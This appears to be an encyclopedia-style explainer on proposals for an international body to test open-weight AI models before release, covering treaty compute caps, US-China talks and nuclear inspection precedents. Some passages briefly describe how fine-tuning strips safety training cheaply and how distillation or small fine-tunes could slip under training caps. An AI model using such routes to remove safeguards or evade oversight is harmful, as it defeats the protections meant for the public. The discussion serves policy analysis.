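# International review of open-weight AI models before release

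## Open-weight models and why a training limit leaves release undecided

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Researchers worried about very powerful AI have drafted treaty text that would limit the computing power a developer may use to train a model. Such a limit does not cover release, so a developer who stays under it can still publish the finished weights online, and nobody can take them back.

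International pre-release review is an idea for closing that gap. A treaty organisation, the review body, would test a finished model before a developer in a member state (a Party) could publish the model's weights. Its tests, called capability evaluations, would measure what the model can do, above all in areas such as cyberattack and biological weapons. No such body exists, and no known draft treaty would require one's approval before publication.

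The training cap limits the size of a training run, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations the run uses. Drafters express the cap in FLOP, where each FLOP is a single operation.

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, notes that many developers share the weights but withhold the training data and code. Outsiders then cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can retrain it for new purposes, and that ability is what matters for risk. Licences do little to prevent this. The report cites the allegation that Meta's open models were used in Chinese military work although the licence forbade it.

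### What a developer gives up by publishing

Developers usually offer a closed model as a hosted service, keeping the weights on computers they control while users send requests over the internet. Because the developer controls access, it can watch for misuse, filter requests, ban a customer, repair a broken safeguard and, as a last resort, withdraw the model. Publishing the weights ends that control permanently, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. People can then copy the weights, pass them on and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

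Some safeguards, chiefly training to refuse harmful requests, are part of the model itself and remain in place when its weights are released. They are fragile, because fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) can remove them, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. Özcan and colleagues also cite research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for a harmless purpose. When AISI tested recent open models, refusals barely slowed the work.

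A treaty could ban open publication outright, but substantial benefits would be lost. An organisation can run an open model without sending its data to anyone, adapt it to a particular job and rely on it not to change unexpectedly. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, requires access to the weights. A ban would remove these benefits even for models that add no danger, which is a reason to want a way of distinguishing those models from the ones that do.

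Governments already test models, but they do so through national institutes. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), each answer to one government, and no treaty obliges other states to accept their findings. Özcan and colleagues describe the cooperation between such institutes and developers as voluntary. Much of the testing also comes too late to affect release. AISI's July study covered models that were already public, and the institute planned to add Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, only once its weights were out. Defenders can learn from such tests what to prepare for, but testing at that stage cannot keep a dangerous model off the internet. A review under the treaty would have to bind developers in every Party and conclude while the weights were still private.

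### What the training cap settles

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, has published a full draft treaty that would cap AI training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) aims to stop anyone building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It would have Parties prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the training a model gets after its main run. This limit is aimed mainly at models that existed before the agreement.

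Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, take around a week to perform 10^22 operations. They would take about two years to reach the cap.

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit training compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. That reason no longer applies once training ends, because testers can then examine the finished model. The draft gives its technical body some power to inspect models and pause runs in the monitored band, but the article on training sets no conditions on publishing the weights of a permitted model.

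A fixed compute limit also allows more capable models over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of ability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the compute needed has historically fallen by a factor of three a year. If that continues, a permitted run of 10^24 FLOP will produce what would have taken 3 × 10^24 at the start of the agreement after one year, and about 9 × 10^24 after two. The draft includes estimates for two open-weight models of 2025, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. Both exceed the cap. At the same rate of improvement, a lawful run would match DeepSeek-R1 after about 15 months and gpt-oss-120b after about 18, and the developer could publish the result.

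Because of this drift, Scher and colleagues' draft restricts research as well as compute. Parties would prohibit or control work on more efficient training methods and better AI chips. Nobody can say how far this would slow the trend. Purely for illustration, the right-hand column below uses a yearly factor of 1.5 instead of 3.

| Years into the agreement | What a 10^24 run matches at a threefold yearly fall | What it matches at a 1.5-fold yearly fall |
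|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10^24 | 1 × 10^24 |
| 1 | 3 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 |
| 2 | 9 × 10^24 | 2.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^25 | 3.4 × 10^24 |
| 4 | 8.1 × 10^25 | 5.1 × 10^24 |

Even at the slower rate, lawful training reaches DeepSeek-R1's level within three and a half years. Real progress is less steady than the rates in either column. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind current language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, roughly as much as two years of the usual trend.

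The draft allows the cap to be lowered as methods improve. The head of the technical body can change the thresholds immediately where delay would be a security risk, but the change lasts only thirty days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, agrees to keep it. To keep ability constant for two years at the threefold rate, the cap would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That might work for a while, but inspectors would have to watch ever smaller groups of chips, and Scher and colleagues warn that consumer computers would eventually come within the dangerous range. Deciding how far to lower the cap would also require much the same testing of permitted models as a release review.

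Distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, complicates the compute count further. The new model gains abilities that its own training compute would not otherwise have produced. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the agreement would let people keep using existing AI, so strong teachers would be plentiful. The agreement's definition of a training run covers computation that optimises a model's parameters, but does not clearly include the compute used to train the teacher. The technical body could leave distillation off its list of approved techniques, but that list applies only to runs above 10^22 FLOP.

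Post-training also makes a model more capable, and once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can do it. A group with 16 H100s could spend a week improving a downloaded model and stay just under 10^22 FLOP, without reporting to anyone. The draft's chip controls would not cover ordinary use either, because they require monitored facilities only for clusters larger than 16 H100s or the equivalent. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model of about 600 billion parameters at two bytes per parameter. For models whose weights were public before the agreement, Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can prevent their use and aim only to block large modifications. The same reasoning applies to any model that a developer publishes afterwards.

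These sums show that lawful models would improve, but not that they would be dangerous. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b are already public, so a new model that only equalled them would carry little marginal risk, the danger a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The argument for review rests on the later rows of the table, sudden advances in method, and models whose particular skills exceed what their training compute would suggest.

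### Open models and diplomacy in late 2026

Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. In the opinion piece *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. A release review would therefore affect China most at first. Hedlin argues that an American proposal for common safety rules would look like a pretext for hobbling Chinese industry unless the United States had comparable open models of its own.

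In its July study, AISI found that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months in cyber ability, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks in fields such as reverse engineering and cryptography. On these, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated networks in which a model must carry out an attack from first entry onwards. AISI estimates that one of these attacks, which has 32 steps, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in it as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. AISI gives the network result less weight because it rests on a small number of simulations.

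The study covers only cyber ability, and AISI cautioned that it does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that a later joint evaluation by AISI and CAISI placed Kimi K3 ahead of GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading American models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had used outside data to put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months for AI in general.

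All these measurements were taken with no cap on training. Under a cap, developers could no longer train larger closed models, while permitted open models would keep improving as methods improved. The gap between open and closed models could then shrink even if open developers moved no faster.

For now, each company decides which models to publish. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for open release, so one developer could publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

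In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). They had already held a first session during that month's trade talks, as China's commerce ministry announced in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The channel is for incidents that have already started. The two governments have not said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, as Elias Mercer noted in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

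The dialogue between the US and China comes closer to addressing release. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Exchanging methods is a much smaller step than letting an international body test a rival's unreleased model. The two sides may also need to agree first on what they are testing for. An October commentary, 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, put a shared definition of "major risk" first on its suggested agenda and argued that later coordination would be impossible without it.

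Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi also called for coordination on AI security risks, but Trump opposed global regulation of AI at the same summit (Mercer, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, EconoTimes, 2026). If that remains American policy, the United States is unlikely to join an international review body.

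It is unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentions no separate session, and on 24 November a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still gave November as the date of the next round. In the article, Gilad Abiri proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

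## What has been proposed and what powers the reviewer would have

Several groups have proposed that outsiders test advanced AI models, but for different purposes. Some would use the results to decide whether a developer may continue training. Others want common standards for release, and the most detailed treaty draft would use tests mainly to update its own limits. The proposals are easiest to compare by what triggers a test, who carries it out, whether the result is binding, and who can overrule it.

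### Testing in the MIRI draft

MIRI's draft treaty already contains much of what a release review would need. Under Article XIII, the agreement's permanent staff, the Coalition Technical Body, may require tests of any model produced by a declared training run. Parties must declare runs above 10^22 FLOP, so the article covers the larger permitted models but not the smallest. The body's officials would carry out the tests at their own facilities or in monitored data centres, under confidentiality rules.

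The only official use of the results is to show whether the treaty's thresholds and research restrictions need revising. In their notes on the article, Scher and colleagues want the technical body to track how capable models are at each level of training compute, and to notice when a new way of prompting makes an old model perform much better. They expect the tests to look for dangerous abilities in particular fields, and suggest reviewers could search the training data for signs that a developer was preparing a model to automate AI research.

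A bad test result would therefore change the rules only for later models. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, and testers find that it gives serious help with biological weapons. The head of the technical body could lower the cap to 5 × 10^23 the same day, and nobody could lawfully repeat the run. But the existing model would remain lawful, and its developer could publish the weights. The technical body can order a pause only in training when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and this model's training has already finished.

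The draft does include a veto at an earlier stage. Inspectors representing the United States and China must approve every declared training run in writing before it starts, and either side can refuse or demand changes. An inspector might try to make approval conditional on a promise to keep the weights private, but the article does not mention such a condition, and the checks it lists concern the training code and methods. Inspectors would also have to decide before anyone knows what the model will be able to do.

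No other article sets a rule for publishing weights. Article VIII bars Parties from publishing prohibited research, which would cover a paper describing a banned training method but probably not the weights of a model made with approved methods. In an appendix on steps governments could take today, Scher and colleagues recommend working with China on standards for open-weight models and for evaluations of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Another appendix describes a possible route to the treaty that includes a stage in which the two countries would notify each other before major deployments. The treaty itself does not require work on these standards or the notifications.

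The treaty omits release review because its authors want to stop anyone from training a dangerous model in the first place. They argue that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, governments would have to control its use as well as its training, which would take more invasive measures. A release review would be a second safeguard against permitted models that turn out to be more dangerous than the people who set the cap expected. Adding one would be simple in principle, because the two governments on the treaty's Executive Council could amend the text by consensus.

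Each council member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If the two governments kept that rule for release verdicts, its effect would depend on whether developers need permission to publish. If they do, either government could block any model, including the other country's, by vetoing its clearance. Neither could force a release, because vetoing a refusal would still leave the developer without permission. If developers may instead publish unless the body refuses, China could allow a Chinese model to be released by vetoing the refusal, and the United States could do the same for an American one.

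*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, has the same training cap but a different way of making decisions. Its 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states from different regions. Most decisions would need a simple majority, and no member would have a veto. With the minimum of ten members present, six votes could change a training threshold even if the United States and China both objected. The same procedure would protect a release verdict from interference by one government. It would also make it harder to persuade the United States and China, the two countries whose participation matters most, to join, since Scher and colleagues expect powerful states to do so only if the agreement suits their security and economic interests.

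### Audits, tiers and shared standards

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional AI safety treaty" in which test results have more direct consequences. Training a model with more compute than a threshold set by national AI security institutes would trigger audits. Public testers would examine the model at intervals during its development, with some access to its inner workings. If they judged the risk from misuse or loss of human control unacceptable, the states in the treaty would have to make the developer pause.

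That pause applies to development, and the proposal includes no separate decision on whether to publish a finished model. Adding one would require little change, because the auditors already have to consider malicious use, which depends heavily on who can obtain the weights. Security rules are a harder problem. They may prevent an institute from running the most sensitive tests on foreign models, and the institutes would then have to accept each other's results. Since Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open models, the United States would be relying on Chinese testers unless an international body could run the tests.

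Scholefield and colleagues also review earlier proposals. In several, including one from the campaign group PauseAI, evaluation results decide whether a developer may deploy a model. Publishing weights is a form of deployment, so these proposals come close to a release review. However, their triggers are often poorly suited to a low training cap. PauseAI would start regulating at 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's cap, although it adds other triggers, such as expected capabilities beyond those of OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4. Robert Trager and colleagues suggest 10^24 FLOP, which would leave nothing to review below the cap. Tolga Bilge proposes 10^23 FLOP, and Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil propose 10^21 FLOP. Either threshold would cover some models that the cap permits.

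Trager and colleagues propose that an international organisation certify countries instead of models. A certified country would have to meet international standards and restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries. If this were applied to open-weight models, each government would review its own developers' models, and international inspectors would check the government's procedures. The organisation would need far fewer testers, but each government would be judging its own industry.

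Özcan and colleagues propose publishing models under tiers of access, with more openness for models that have stronger evidence of safety. Most models would remain free to download. A model that exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value might go only to researchers who had passed checks, much as UK Biobank controls access to medical data. Other users could experiment with it in a closed environment without obtaining the weights. AI security institutes would develop the thresholds and test methods. Their international network could help align this work, because formal standards bodies such as ISO work too slowly. Özcan and colleagues call for enforceable standards but give no particular body the power to refuse a release. Their main contribution to the design of a review is a set of outcomes between publication and complete secrecy.

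In June 2026, Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, and the computer scientist Stephen Casper proposed a lighter arrangement in The Wire China. American and Chinese experts would form a working group, with advice from leading developers. They would begin by exchanging concerns and good practice, and could later produce shared standards for high-risk open-weight models. The two governments could start the group without a treaty.

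Loke and Casper see open models as a good place to begin because anyone can download the weights and check them, so neither country has to trust the other. But until a model is released, its weights are as secret as a closed model's, and a reviewer would need the kind of access that rivals hesitate to give. Publication would still give the reviewer a reason to be honest about the models it clears, because outsiders could repeat the tests and expose a dangerous model that it had let through. They could not check a refusal, because the weights would stay private.

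Chinese authorities already do some related work. According to The Wire China, the country's internet regulator urged developers of open models in 2025 to assess security flaws more thoroughly, and a government-affiliated think tank tested 15 leading open coding models for misuse and other risks. The United Nations' Global Digital Compact of 2024 includes a commitment to set up an independent scientific panel on AI. Scholefield and colleagues discuss the panel as a way to build a shared understanding of the risks, which is different from ruling on individual models.

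The broadest call for testing came in a July 2026 post by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which published the post and sells access to its closed Claude models. Amodei argued that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing before release. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment, meaning whether a model reliably pursues the goals its developers intend. He said testing would have to be global to be effective, which would require the Chinese government's agreement. He thinks this may be possible because China also has an interest in preventing AI-assisted biological weapons.

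Amodei did not specify who would run the tests or what would happen to a model that failed. The United States has so far set up only a voluntary framework for testing before release. In the same post, Amodei also urged the American government to keep advanced chips out of China and to crack down on large-scale distillation. Chinese officials may be reluctant to submit their companies' models to a scheme whose supporters also want to slow those companies down.

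| Proposal | What triggers a test | Who tests | What the result binds | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | A request by the technical body, for declared runs | The international technical body | Nothing for the tested model, though treaty limits may change | The United States or China |
| Scholefield and colleagues | Training compute above a threshold | National institutes or other public bodies | Development, which states must pause if the risk is unacceptable | Not specified |
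| Özcan and colleagues | Plans to release an advanced model openly | Developers and institutes, using common standards | The level of access, if governments enforce the standards | Not specified |
| Loke and Casper, in The Wire China | No common test at first | Each country separately | Nothing at first | Each government decides for itself |
| Amodei, for Anthropic | Sufficient capability, whether open or closed | Not specified | Developers must submit to testing, with no stated penalty for failing | Not specified |

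### The dispute over conditional release

Supporters of conditional release argue that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, while a government can end a delay at any time. Özcan and colleagues add examples of how unevenly developers now make release decisions. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. DeepSeek's updated R1, which has open weights, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows that companies treat models of similar general ability differently, but it does not prove that R1 was dangerous, because general benchmarks do not measure knowledge of weapons. OpenAI delayed an open-weight model that summer on safety grounds, but did so under its own framework, with no outside oversight.

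Many technology companies see restrictions as the greater danger. In July 2026, the Chinese open model Kimi K3 appeared to approach the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered action against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and dozens of other companies signed a letter urging Washington not to restrict them. Google and OpenAI signed later, but Anthropic did not. Critics including the White House AI adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business.

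The signatories argued that open weights widen access to the AI economy, strengthen competition and give customers more control. They also claimed that open weights make safeguards easier to develop, and that broad access to capable models helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei disputes both safety claims in his reply. The first is similar to a belief that Özcan and colleagues describe among developers, that public scrutiny finds safety problems more thoroughly than internal testing. If the second is correct, a review that holds back a strong model also keeps it from the people who would use it to find and repair weaknesses.

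Amodei accepts much of the economic case but thinks the opposite of the safety claims is at least as likely to be true. His main example is biology, where a sufficiently capable model might help an attacker quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic-level virus, while defence takes years even in the best case, as it did under Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme. He wants rigorous testing to settle such questions. Testing would settle only part of the disagreement, because it can show what a model would let an attacker do but not how fast a health service or a software company would respond.

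The letter opposed restrictions on open models as a category, so a company could sign it and still accept testing of the most capable ones. Amodei points to recent industry proposals for such testing, which would apply regardless of a model's country of origin and exempt less capable models. But the same test would be a greater burden on open developers, because a company with a closed model that failed could add filters and monitoring and then offer it as a service, while someone who wanted to publish the weights would have to change the model itself. Amodei mentions research on training models in separable modules, which might eventually make such changes easier.

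In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues more broadly against restricting access, starting with the countries that cannot train advanced models. Only 30 countries have public cloud regions that offer graphics processors, the chips that run most AI. The United States and China host 49 of these regions, and the rest of the world has 52. The United States has about three quarters of the world's computing performance in large clusters of these chips. Organisations elsewhere can still run smaller open models on ordinary servers, and Gomes argues that without this option they would depend on foreign providers.

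A review would have this effect only for the models it refused, but the complaint about power would remain. Under MIRI's voting rules, the two countries with the most computing power would decide which new models everyone else could download. The 15-member council would address that complaint better, because ten of its members would hold elected seats.

Gomes also argues that restriction drives activity to places where nobody can supervise it. The paper cites an American case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69 per cent knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. Both examples show people evading controls on products already on the market. A model whose weights have never left the developer is much harder to obtain without theft, so the evidence counts more strongly against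 a ban on using published models than against a review before publication. Users could still turn to an unreviewed model from a country outside the treaty. Gomes accepts that monitored cloud services with subsidised access would keep more users under supervision, and the tiered scheme could provide something similar for models that failed a review.

The paper's third objection concerns fine-tuning. Researchers cited by Gomes undid the safety training of OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents, through the company's own fine-tuning service. The attack also worked on Meta's open Llama-2. Gomes therefore argues that restricting downloads leaves the underlying weakness in place. But a company that hosts a model can inspect what customers submit for fine-tuning or close the service, and neither measure would stop someone from fine-tuning weights that are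 already public.

Gomes would rather regulate the hardware. New AI chips would contain tamper-resistant parts that record large training runs and report regularly to an oversight authority. This approach would also miss a ten-example fine-tune, which would fall far below any sensible threshold for recording. Older chips would stay outside the system for years. For models at roughly the current frontier, Gomes would also tie each running copy to registered hardware to prevent unauthorised copying. People probably could not freely download and run such a model. This requirement would be stricter than a release review, because it would apply to every model above a certain size, including those that testers found harmless. Gomes also considers evaluation before release a useful initial filter.

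### A ladder of powers

A treaty could give the review body any of four levels of power over publication. At every level, Parties would need national laws to make their developers comply, since an international body has no police of its own. Scholefield and colleagues also leave enforcement to states.

The weakest power is notification. A developer would tell the review body that it intended to publish a model and could then go ahead, while the body warned governments and software companies to prepare. MIRI's appendix includes a similar advance notice of deployments, but one government would give it to another. Loke and Casper's working group would start with slightly less power, because nobody would have to report a planned release.

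An advisory body would test the model and give its opinion, but the developer or its government would decide whether to release it. Article XIII gives MIRI's technical body the means to do this but does not provide for an opinion on release. The tiered scheme is also advisory as long as its standards are voluntary, as is Amodei's proposal if mandatory testing means only that a developer must have its model tested. Advice could still influence developers, since a company that ignored a public warning would have trouble defending itself after an accident. But the least cautious developers, whose models most need review, are also the most likely to ignore the advice.

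A power of delay would let the body hold back a release for a limited time. None of these proposals gives an international body that power over weights. The nearest equivalent is the pause in the conditional treaty, but it applies to development and lasts until testers are satisfied, so it works much like a veto.

If the reviewer had a veto, a developer could not publish a model without clearance. MIRI's draft gives the United States and China this power over larger training runs, and the earlier proposals that tie deployment to evaluation results come close to it for releases. Amodei's proposal would also create a veto if developers could not release a model that failed the test. How strict a veto was in practice would depend on whether the developer had to prove that a model was safe or the reviewer had to prove that it was dangerous. Scholefield and colleagues describe two positions. Miotti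 and Wasil want developers to provide positive evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries, while Luca Righetti wants tests clear enough to persuade policymakers that a model is dangerous. Many results will prove neither safety nor danger, and models with such results could be released only if the burden of proof were on the reviewer.

The body could have different powers for different dangers. Delay is useful when defenders can use the time. A model that is good at finding software flaws could go first to the companies that maintain the software, and be published once they had fixed the worst ones. If Amodei is right that defence against a pandemic virus takes years, a delay of a few months would achieve much less against a model that helped people make one, and only a veto would give much protection.

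## What existing international inspection bodies show

A review body would need a working procedure as well as legal powers, and governments have inspected dangerous technologies across borders for decades. The best-known inspection body is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) ranks the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes as the strongest precedents for binding rules on AI. Both rely on advance declarations from governments, much as a release review would rely on developers submitting their models, but neither decides what anyone may publish. The European Commission has had powers over AI models themselves since August 2026, though it uses them differently from how a release review body would.

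### How a new nuclear plant comes under inspection

Most countries without nuclear weapons accept IAEA checks, called safeguards, under agreements based on *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (IAEA, 1972), usually known as INFCIRC/153. The agreements cover all nuclear material in a country's peaceful activities, and their only purpose is to verify that none of it goes into weapons.

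Under a rule called modified Code 3.1, a government must send the IAEA early design information as soon as it decides to build or authorise a nuclear plant. The older rule required this information only 180 days before nuclear material entered the plant, according to the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary. The agency's board changed the deadline in 1992. Plant designers can voluntarily consult the IAEA even earlier, a practice that Whitlock (2024) describes as supplementing, not replacing, the duty to declare.

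Design information covers the plant's purpose, capacity, location and layout, the route material will take through it, and the operator's accounting methods. IAEA staff check that the documents are complete and use them to plan inspections. They divide the plant into accounting areas and choose where to measure material and where to put seals and cameras. Inspectors then visit the finished plant to confirm that it matches the design information, and they can repeat this check until the plant is decommissioned. If the operator plans a change that affects safeguards, the government must report it early enough for the inspectors to adapt.

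A government does not need the IAEA's permission to start a reactor. The IAEA's model agreement lists what the agency may use design information for, and all of those uses concern planning inspections.

Once the plant is running, the operator records every batch of material, and the government reports changes in stock within 30 days of the end of the month. Inspectors compare the reports with the records and take their own measurements. At the end of each accounting period, they take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with the material actually present. The IAEA states any difference and its margin of error. If the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing, its board can take the matter to the UN Security Council. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that the IAEA cannot punish anyone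 itself.

A release review could copy two practices from safeguards, early notice and checking the finished product against the declaration. A developer could tell the review body about a planned release when training began, and the two could agree on tests while training continued. Refusing a release would need a different legal basis, because safeguards include no power to refuse.

One piece of safeguards equipment comes close to a release check. The IAEA's glossary describes a system that compares an operator's declarations with instrument readings almost immediately. When they match, it notifies the operator that the next step may go ahead, even if that step is irreversible, such as welding shut a canister of spent fuel. Open-weight models should also be checked before the irreversible step, which is their release. But the weld matters only because it makes later inspection harder, whereas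 publishing a dangerous model causes harm directly.

Under nuclear safeguards, inspectors may measure material before it leaves a country, and the exporting country's safeguards on it end only when the receiving country has taken over responsibility. When a developer publishes model weights, however, anyone with an internet connection can download them, and no government takes over responsibility for what the recipients do.

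### Deadlines and error rates

The official aim of safeguards is to detect the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material in time, and to deter diversion through the risk of early discovery. The IAEA has put numbers on both the quantity and the time. A significant quantity is roughly the amount from which a nuclear explosive might be made, allowing for losses in manufacture. Conversion time is how long a country would need to turn the material into metal weapon parts if it already had the necessary plants and had tested the process.

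The table takes its quantities and conversion times from the IAEA's 2022 glossary and its detection goals from the 2001 edition. The agency may allow itself more time for detection in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
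| The same materials in unused compounds, such as oxides | The same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in used reactor fuel | The same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

In the first row, the conversion time is shorter than the detection goal. A well-prepared government that removed plutonium metal just after an inspection could have the weapon parts ready before the next one. This gap is tolerated because a government that expects to be caught may not try, and one that did would still have to assemble the weapon. For open weights, the equivalent of conversion time is the time it takes to download a file. Checks after publication, however frequent, would come too late to stop the first copies.

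Inspectors rarely measure everything, so the IAEA also decides how likely a check should be to find missing material. The 2022 glossary gives three common levels, 20, 50 and 90 per cent. The number of items to check is

n = N(1 − β^(1/D)), rounded up,

where N is the number of items in the store, β is the accepted chance of missing a diversion, and D is the number of items a thief would have to empty to obtain the amount of concern.

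Suppose a store holds 100 containers with 2 kilograms of plutonium in each. A thief would have to empty four of them to obtain a significant quantity, so D is 4. Inspectors must check 44 containers for a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that is empty, 16 for a 50 per cent chance, and 6 for a 20 per cent chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise an empty container when they measure it.

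The agency also limits false alarms, in which a statistical test indicates a loss when nothing has been taken. The 2022 glossary gives a typical rate of 1 per cent per test, while the 2001 edition allowed up to 5 per cent. A common response to an unclear result is to count the plant's stock again, which is slow and expensive. In AI review, a false alarm could instead keep a harmless model from the public.

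A review body could publish its error targets, as the IAEA does, but it could not calculate a sample size in the same way. The IAEA's formula works because inspectors know how many containers there are and how much plutonium is dangerous. Nobody has a list of all the harmful tasks a model might perform, and governments have not agreed on how to measure a dangerous level of capability. Panda (2026), in *Trust, but P(verify)*, draws on nuclear experience to argue that such definitions are tedious to settle but critical to verification.

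Accounting for weights would not help much either. Inspectors can detect a theft of plutonium because some of the stock is missing, but copying a weights file leaves the original intact. An inspector could confirm that no chips were missing from a data centre without learning whether an employee had taken a copy of the model.

### Hidden programmes and exempt powers

The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a declaration is correct and the harder task of checking that it is complete. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that the discovery of secret nuclear work in Iraq in 1991, and later in Iran, depended partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. In Iran, an opposition group exposed the work in 2002, and IAEA inspections followed. The agency had begun to strengthen its methods in 1993, and in 1997 its board approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that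 gives inspectors more information and access.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) uses the same distinction between correct and complete declarations as the starting point for checking rules on large-scale AI. In a release review, a declaration would be correct if the developer later published the same model that reviewers had tested, which they could confirm by comparing digital fingerprints of the two sets of files. Declarations would be complete if no developer published a model without submitting it. An unsubmitted release would be easier to detect than a hidden enrichment plant because it is visible to everyone, but reviewers would often learn of it only after people had begun downloading the model.

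Nuclear safeguards are weakest in the countries that matter most for AI. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states, but only at selected facilities in the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises these five as nuclear-weapon states and does not require them to accept safeguards. Each has volunteered some or all of its civilian plants, and the IAEA chooses which of those to inspect. They volunteered partly to reassure other countries that inspections would not put those countries' nuclear industries at a commercial disadvantage.

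The same arrangement for AI would let the American and Chinese governments decide which of their developers' models the review body could see. Other countries could reasonably object, since their own companies would face the delays. A treaty could avoid this by requiring every Party to submit models on the same terms, but the United States and China would then have to accept more intrusion than they ever accepted at civilian nuclear plants.

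*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* identifies two further weaknesses. Permanent members of the Security Council can shield themselves and their allies from sanctions, and countries can leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with limited consequences, as North Korea did in 2003. A release review governed by MIRI's two-country council would share the first weakness. A country that left MIRI's proposed treaty could also let its developers publish models the next day, and every remaining Party would face the consequences.

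### Chemical weapons inspections

Like AI models, many chemicals have both industrial and military uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sorts chemicals of concern into three lists according to their danger and their civilian usefulness. Governments must declare plants that handle more than a set amount. The threshold ranges from one kilogram to one tonne for chemicals on the second list, and is 30 tonnes for mass-produced chemicals on the third. Governments must also declare these plants' expected production before each year begins.

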